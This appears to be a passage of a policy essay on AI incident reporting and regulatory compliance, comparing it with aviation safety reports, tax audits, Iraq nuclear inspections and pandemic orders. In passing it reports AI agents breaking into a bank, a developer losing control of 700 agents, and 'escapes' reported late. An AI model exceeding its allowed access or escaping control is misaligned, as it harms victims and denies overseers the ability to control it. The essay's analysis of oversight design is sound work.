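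Relief is much easier to defend for victims than for developers. A bank didn't build the agent that broke into it, so protecting the bank does little to reduce the developer's incentive to contain its agents. The bank's report would also give the government evidence the developer does not control, as Hugging Face's disclosure did in July. The bank might spend less on its own security if it expected leniency, but a 12-month limit and a requirement to have reasonable protections would reduce that risk. Relief for developers would be harder to justify unless it applied only to prompt and complete reports.

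Federal agencies can promise leniency only in their own cases. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue, and a candid report might show them what failed and what the engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that these details are as valuable to a prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Anthropic, which filed in October to sell shares to the public, may soon be exposed to shareholder suits as well.

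A company also needs to know what it is liable for before it can judge how much the relief is worth. Michael said on November 4 that within a week or two the Force would publish the laws that already apply to AI developers. According to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*, he wanted to give the public confidence in the companies, because otherwise "535 legislators" might write a law that could "kill the industry". Congress has to decide sooner whether to renew a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats, which was due to expire in December.

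### How aviation separates reports from punishment

American aviation has dealt with a similar problem for half a century. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme for reporting mistakes and hazards. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over receiving the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it has learned.

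Under the FAA's Advisory Circular 00-46, a pilot who reports an accidental violation within 10 days can avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA can still record the violation. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. The policy keeps most of the deterrent against reckless flying while making it safe to admit an honest mistake.

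One leader of the Super Intelligence Force chairs the FTC, which is investigating the companies that are supposed to report to the Force. Another, Michael, is building the reporting system from inside the Pentagon, which is still in court with Anthropic. A company that sends the Force a frank account of a failure may therefore be giving evidence to an agency that is investigating it or facing it in court.

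Leaving names out of reports would protect AI companies less than it protects people in aviation. NASA receives tens of thousands of aviation reports a year, so a report without a name is hard to trace. Only a few companies run frontier agents, and everyone would know which one had lost control of 700 of them. Confidentiality would work better for individual engineers, who could describe a near-miss without revealing who had noticed it. For companies, the more useful lesson from aviation is to send reports to a body that doesn't punish anyone. NIST is the obvious candidate because it writes standards and can't fine companies, and the October practices already list it as one place to send reports.

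### The government's testing centre

The testing centre inside NIST, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, would be a natural place to analyse these reports. It examined Fable 5's safeguards in June. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent about 570 H100s for a year and leave nothing for salaries. The centre therefore has to rely partly on the companies it tests, and Anthropic promised in June to provide computing power for government testing.

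The centre has also lost two directors. The administration hired the first in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now runs the centre as well. In August Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its assessments.

Testing agents is difficult even for a well-funded office. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies these tests, told the Associated Press that there is no standard way to check how safely an agent behaves in the real world. Older tests looked only at the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, so an agent could pass despite making a serious mistake along the way. To catch such mistakes, someone has to examine every step the agent took, which takes far more work.

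Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked by the White House to report informally to one of the White House's offices. Critics worry that the White House could soften findings that embarrass the technology industry or contradict the president. Outsiders would struggle to detect this because the centre no longer publishes its findings. The arrangement could also discourage companies from reporting candidly to the centre, since the Force's leaders answer to the White House too.

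Others argue that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is a serious argument, because an understaffed independent office can't do much testing, and agencies that the White House ignores often lose budget fights. The arrangement might also help the centre get access to models from companies that want to stay on good terms with the president. But the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, and there is no public sign of extra funding yet.

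CISA has more experience than any other agency of working with power companies and hospitals on cyberattacks. It helped write the October practices but has no place on the Force. Experts told Geller (2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*) that the Force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

Companies are setting up more of their own oversight. When the accord's six signers met the Force on December 3, they promised to announce by the end of the year how they would keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. They also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027, CNA reported. The reported milestones don't include a deadline for telling a victim or the government about an incident.

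As in Illinois, the companies will hire their own auditors, and they can limit what those auditors see. Congress could provide a more independent check by funding the centre properly and requiring it to publish a summary of each assessment that leaves out details that would help an attacker.

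## Compliance and trust in tax, nuclear and pandemic rules

Nobody has measured how many developers obey the new AI reporting rules. Most of the rules have been in force for less than two years, and regulators that rely on developers' own figures can't count those who don't report. There is more evidence about compliance with older rules. Tax agencies audit samples of taxpayers, nuclear inspectors eventually learned how much they had missed in Iraq, and the COVID-19 pandemic let researchers compare how people in different places responded to similar orders.

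### Income that somebody else reports

An American employer tells the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, what it paid each worker, and it also takes the tax out of the worker's pay. A bank reports the interest it pays but normally withholds nothing. When a plumber's customers pay in cash, usually nobody sends the agency a record. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) shows how much income people misreport in each situation:

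| What the IRS gets from others | Example | Share of income misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Full reports, and the tax itself | Wages | 1% |
| Full reports only | Pensions, interest | 6% |
| Little or nothing | Profits of the self-employed | 55% |

These are shares of income, not of people. Suppose three plumbers each earn $100,000. If one reports all of it, another reports $35,000 and the third reports nothing, they have hidden $165,000 of $300,000, or 55%. Of the tax that Americans failed to pay on time for 2022, $179 billion was on income that third parties barely report, and $9 billion was on wages.

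The rates come from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, and the IRS assumes that behaviour has not changed since. Auditors miss some income, so the agency adds a statistical estimate of it, with no margin of error. Johnson complains in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the update due in autumn 2025 is late. He was the agency's chief data officer when it published the 2022 figures, which were still the latest in mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026).

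People who want to hide income may choose cash work, so the comparison doesn't prove that outside reports cause honesty. Better evidence comes from Denmark. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven and colleagues, 2011) used thorough audits of randomly chosen taxpayers and found almost no evasion on income that employers and banks had reported, but a lot on income that only the taxpayer had reported. Kleven and colleagues concluded that most Danes pay because they can't cheat successfully, rather than because they are unwilling to cheat.

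A developer's compute report resembles a plumber's tax return more than an employee's, but this doesn't show that developers hide half of their compute. A plumber saves tax on every dollar he leaves out, whereas a developer far above a threshold gains nothing by understating its compute by 10%. Developers close to a threshold do have an incentive to underreport, as the plumber does. Large companies also have more people who know the true figure. The IRS puts voluntary compliance with the corporate income tax at 87%, though it says it lacks data on some corporate evasion.

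The tax figures are a strong argument for getting a second record from a cloud provider, a chip seller or a power company. They may also support having third parties help enforce the rules, since misreporting falls from 6% to 1% when the payer withholds the tax as well as reporting the income. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's idea of having cloud providers check for a notification before they supply large-scale compute would work in a similar way. However, a company that trains on its own chips has no cloud provider to make that check, just as a self-employed person has no employer to withhold tax.

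### When the authority knows and the firm shrugs

A second record is much less useful if the authority can't act on it. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studied almost 8,000 notices that Ecuador's tax agency sent to companies whose declared revenue was lower than their customers, banks and other sources had reported. The agency asked the companies to correct their returns, but only 10% to 20% did. Some notices never arrived, and legal limits made it hard to prosecute companies that ignored theirs.

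Companies that corrected their returns admitted mostly what the agency could prove. When the notice gave the agency's own revenue figure, companies that adjusted their revenue added 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy, and more than a third of those filing corrections matched the figure exactly. When the notice gave no figure, they added only 36 cents. Companies also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. A company told of $100,000 in missing revenue would therefore add about $93,000 in revenue and $89,000 in costs, leaving only $4,000 of new profit to tax. Companies most often put the new costs under "Other Administrative Costs", which is difficult to check.

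Developers could make a similar adjustment in compute reports. Suppose a developer tells the European Commission that a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, but a cloud bill shows that the company used 4 × 10^25. The developer can accept the bill and say that the rest went to failed experiments and running models for customers, neither of which counts toward the threshold. The Commission would then know the company's total compute but still have no notification that the model had crossed the threshold. Ecuador's experience suggests that the Commission should ask for a full breakdown before telling the developer what the bill shows, and use its scarce audit time on the categories that only the developer can see.

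Audits directly bring in a small share of American tax revenue. Audit revenue fell by 35% in the 2025 fiscal year, to $6.5 billion, as the IRS shed thousands of enforcement workers, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* (2026). Total receipts rose 4.2% to $5.3 trillion, so audits brought in about 0.1% of them. The IRS may still need its auditors, because audits take years and taxpayers may be slow to notice that the risk has fallen. But the small share suggests that a small AI office would get more from automatic reports by third parties than from a few more investigators.

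### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and promised not to build nuclear weapons. Like other members without such weapons, it agreed to declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors checked that the material was where Iraq said it was. Meanwhile, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme for a decade. *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004) blames the assumption, shared by governments at the time, that members would keep their word. Governments therefore asked the agency to check what a state had declared, but not to look for what it had left out.

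Some of the secret work took place at a site the inspectors visited regularly, the Tuwaitha research centre. They had seen two reactors, a small store and a small fuel laboratory there. After the 1991 Gulf War they found a whole research area they had never entered, the head of the inspection team recalled in an account quoted by the Washington Institute, a Middle East think tank. There was a huge area behind the site's earth banks, and another inspector remembered briefing colleagues with a single aerial photograph, according to PNNL, an American government laboratory.

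Inspectors check whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Iraq's earlier declarations could pass as correct because the declared uranium was there. A 1991 United Nations document lists both checks among the aims of the first post-war inspections, along with visits to places where officials suspected undeclared work. By then the Security Council had given inspectors the right to go anywhere and question anyone. Iraq hid equipment and cleaned its uranium plants, but inspectors used surprise visits, tips from other governments and tiny particles collected on swabs to uncover most of the nuclear programme by the end of that summer or soon after.

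Even with those rights, the agency took years to remove or destroy the banned items. The Security Council had expected it to finish within 45 days, but it needed until early 1994. Iraq handed over many documents only in August 1995, after the general who had run its weapons programmes left the country. The agency had begun with three professionals, and after staff turnover at the end of 1993, only the leader remembered the earlier work. New AI offices with one employee, or with a third director in a year, could easily have the same problem.

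The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA adopted in 1997, widened what a state must declare and where inspectors may go. A state that accepts it must describe nuclear research that involves no nuclear material, the manufacture of certain equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at a day's notice, or within two hours if they are already at the site, and take samples to look for undeclared work. Baute, who ran the agency's Iraq office, thinks that Iraq could not have done most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha if inspectors had had this authority. His role gave him reason to favor the protocol, but his argument is convincing for a site that inspectors already visited. It is less convincing for a hidden site far away, and the protocol binds only states that agree to it.

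Most AI reporting laws still have the same gap as Iraq's first agreement. An authority can ask whether a developer's report on a declared model is correct, but has little means of learning about a second model or an undeclared cluster. Chip registers and the other checks proposed for compute would serve the same purpose as the protocol's wider declarations. Inspections would also have to be frequent enough to find violations in time. The IAEA uses a "detection time", the longest period that may pass between the diversion of material and its discovery, as the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains. For a hidden training run, a sensible limit would be the three or four months before the developer could publish the weights.

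Nuclear inspectors have some advantages that an AI inspector would lack. Uranium leaves particles that a swab can pick up years later, but a chip used for a training run looks the same afterwards as one used for weather forecasting. An inspector quoted by PNNL noted that much of Iraq's equipment also had civilian uses, and this is true of practically every AI chip. Iraq had also just lost a war and was under sanctions when it admitted inspectors. No developer is in that position, so an AI regulator should secure its inspection rights in the original law. SIPRI (2023), a Swedish institute that studies arms control, lists as one lesson of Iraq and Libya that inspectors find it hard to recover rights they have given away.

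### Trust and pandemic orders

Tax and nuclear inspectors can often check a declaration against a record or a building. But during the COVID-19 pandemic, governments ordered millions of people to stay at home, and police could not watch them all. Researchers asked whether people who trusted their government obeyed more.

Bargain and Aminjonov (2020), in *Trust and compliance to public health policies in times of COVID-19*, compared European regions using location data from mobile phones. They measured trust in politicians with surveys from before the pandemic, so the lockdowns could not have affected the answers. After governments announced lockdowns, people in high-trust regions cut unnecessary trips significantly more than people in low-trust regions, and the difference grew as the rules became stricter. The design removes fixed differences between regions, such as how much people normally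 travel, but it can't rule out other explanations. For example, high-trust regions may have had more residents who could work from home and so found it easier to obey.

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) compared infections in 177 countries. It estimated that if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, the world might have had 12.9% fewer infections, with a range from 5.7% to 17.8%. The figure for trust in other people was 40.3%. Both estimates assume that trust caused the difference, which a comparison of countries can't establish, and the study measured infections rather than compliance. If the larger figure is even roughly right, people's willingness to comply may depend more on whether they expect others to comply than on what they think of the government. Competing AI developers also worry about whether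 their rivals will comply.

Compulsion can also reduce support. *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies* (Schmelz, 2021) reports a survey of 4,799 people in Germany near the end of the first lockdown. Respondents rated how far they would agree with the same measure if it were voluntary and if the government enforced it. Many were less willing to accept vaccination or a contact-tracing app under enforcement, but few felt this way about masks. People who trusted the government objected less to enforcement. The survey measured stated intentions, and people who dislike a mandate may still obey it.

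These studies apply more to the users of AI models than to the developers. Under an access limit, a very large number of people must show identity documents and not share their accounts, and a provider can't watch all of them. A developer has lawyers, competitors and a known address. Its managers may resent a reporting duty, but they will probably comply if they think the authority has the invoices.

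### Whether fair treatment produces obedience

The psychologist Tom Tyler argued in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that people obey the law mainly because they think the authority has a right to give orders. He thought this belief depends heavily on whether officials listen, apply the rules consistently, explain their decisions and treat people with respect. He interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. Their views of the authorities' legitimacy predicted their self-reported compliance better than their fear of punishment did.

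Tyler's evidence is self-reported and concerns everyday offences such as speeding and littering. Nagin and Telep (2017), in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance*, accept that perceived fairness and obedience are correlated but argue that researchers have not shown that one causes the other. For example, someone who already respects the law may judge a traffic stop to be fairer than someone who doesn't.

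Experiments have given mixed results. Police in Queensland, Australia, improved drivers' opinions of them by following a script designed to make roadside stops fairer. *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters* (MacQueen and Bradford, 2015) reports that drivers' satisfaction fell in a Scottish test of a similar approach. In Minnesota, tax officials sent some taxpayers letters appealing to their conscience and others a warning that their returns would get close scrutiny. *Do Normative Appeals Affect Tax Compliance?* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 2001) found little sign that the appeals worked, but the warning did lead people on low and middle incomes to report more.

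A regulator shouldn't expect courteous treatment of companies to make up for missing cloud records. Fair procedure probably matters more for information that no third party has, such as an engineer's account of a near-miss or a company's warning about a jailbreak in a partner's model. Written reasons, published criteria and a prompt hearing are also cheap compared with the verification equipment that would be needed without trust.

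### How many firms have to comply

Suppose ten firms are subject to a rule, and each obeys it with probability 0.95, independently of the others. On average 9.5 of them comply, which sounds excellent. The chance that all ten do is much lower:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

If ten firms each have an independent 95% chance of complying with a rule, the chance that exactly one breaks it is 10 × 0.05 × 0.95^9, or about 32%. A register of training runs that remains useful with one entry missing therefore works about 91% of the time. A ban on publishing model weights fails with the first release, so it works only about 60% of the time. To raise that to 90%, each firm would need about a 99% chance of complying.

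| Rule | What happens if one firm or user breaks it | Compliance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of training runs | One entry is missing and the others stay useful | High |
| Incident reports | Officials miss one event, possibly the worst | Near-complete for serious events; a sample may do for near-misses |
| Limits on who may use a hosted model | An outsider has access until the provider closes the account | Depends on how soon the provider notices |
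| Emergency shutdown of a hosted model | The dangerous model keeps running | Complete, but only from its operator and hosts |
| Ban on publishing weights | Copies spread and nobody can recall them | Complete, from every firm with such a model |

The table probably overstates how well registers work, because the missing entry is unlikely to be random. A developer with something to hide has the strongest reason to stay off the register, and its run may be the one officials most need to know about. The table also slightly understates how well bans work, since publishing a model well behind the best open ones would do little extra damage. But if two foreign developers outside the ban each have an even chance of publishing comparable weights, the chance that nobody publishes falls from 60% to 15%.

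Real firms' decisions are linked because they read the same court rulings, hire from the same law firms and watch what their competitors get away with. If a court casts doubt on a rule, all ten may stop complying in the same week. If the ten always acted together, the chance that all comply would be 95%. If no two firms ever broke the rule together, perhaps because the first breach brought a crackdown, the chance would be 50%. The 60% figure, which assumes independent decisions, lies between these extremes.

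If developers all comply or all break a rule together, the effect depends on the rule. A ban on releasing weights is more likely to prevent every release, and if it fails, ten releases may not be much worse than one. A register has a 5% chance of being empty, instead of occasionally missing an entry. Something similar happened to American compute reports in 2025, when a repeal ended the reporting duty for every developer on the same day.

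### Four kinds of distrust

When firms stop trusting a regulator, incident reporting probably suffers most. A company can supply a compute figure to an agency it dislikes, but a useful incident report requires judgement and candour, and the company has to believe that officials won't use it for some other purpose. The dispute over Fable 5 gave companies reason to doubt this, because a partner's report about a flaw ended in a worldwide shutdown. Voluntary review before release depends on the same trust.

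When regulators stop trusting firms, the firms' own figures and safety frameworks lose much of their value. In 2026, companies lost regulators' trust by reporting escapes weeks or months late. Officials then have to ask for logs, invoices and interviews, which costs honest companies money too. Until 1995, Baute recalls, the Iraqi government tended to let inspectors speak only to a spokesperson on each technical subject. A developer that sends its policy staff to answer every question about a training run invites the same suspicion, which it can reduce by sending the engineers.

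Public distrust of government and AI companies does the most damage to access limits, because users have to hand their passports to a company and accept that a government may see the records. Some will switch to an open-weight model instead. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 62% of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. The experts it surveyed were only slightly more confident. Pew asked these questions in 2024, before the shutdown of Fable 5 and the attack on Hugging Face, so the answers don't measure how those events changed opinion.

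This distrust coexists with support for rules. Gillespie and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. About 70% thought AI needed regulation, and only 43% thought existing laws were adequate. People who want rules but doubt both the companies and the officials have good reason to favour independent auditors who publish their findings. They may be less willing to support a larger budget for an agency whose work they can't see.

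Distrust between governments weakens rules that depend on foreign compliance, especially a ban on publishing model weights and any shared register of chips. No survey measures this distrust directly, but Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) gives a rough indication of how much freedom voters would give leaders to make such agreements. Across 25 countries, a median of 53% of adults trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Leaders could more easily defend an agreement to voters if it relied on inspections instead of American or Chinese promises.

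Inspections don't help if governments ignore the findings. Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and for four years the IAEA could only check sealed uranium there once a year, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. Baute writes that speculation took the place of the missing information. The inspectors returned in late 2002 and carried out 247 inspections at 147 sites. On March 7, 2003, the agency told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, though it wanted more time. The United States and its allies invaded within two weeks, and their own search afterwards found nothing that contradicted the agency's findings.

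Baute partly blames the agency's failure to publicise its earlier results. By 2002 many officials who had followed the case in the 1990s had changed jobs, and few of their successors knew how much the inspectors had already established. The American centre that tests AI models has stopped publishing its assessments. If it later reports that a model is safe, foreign governments will have no public record to help them decide whether to believe it.
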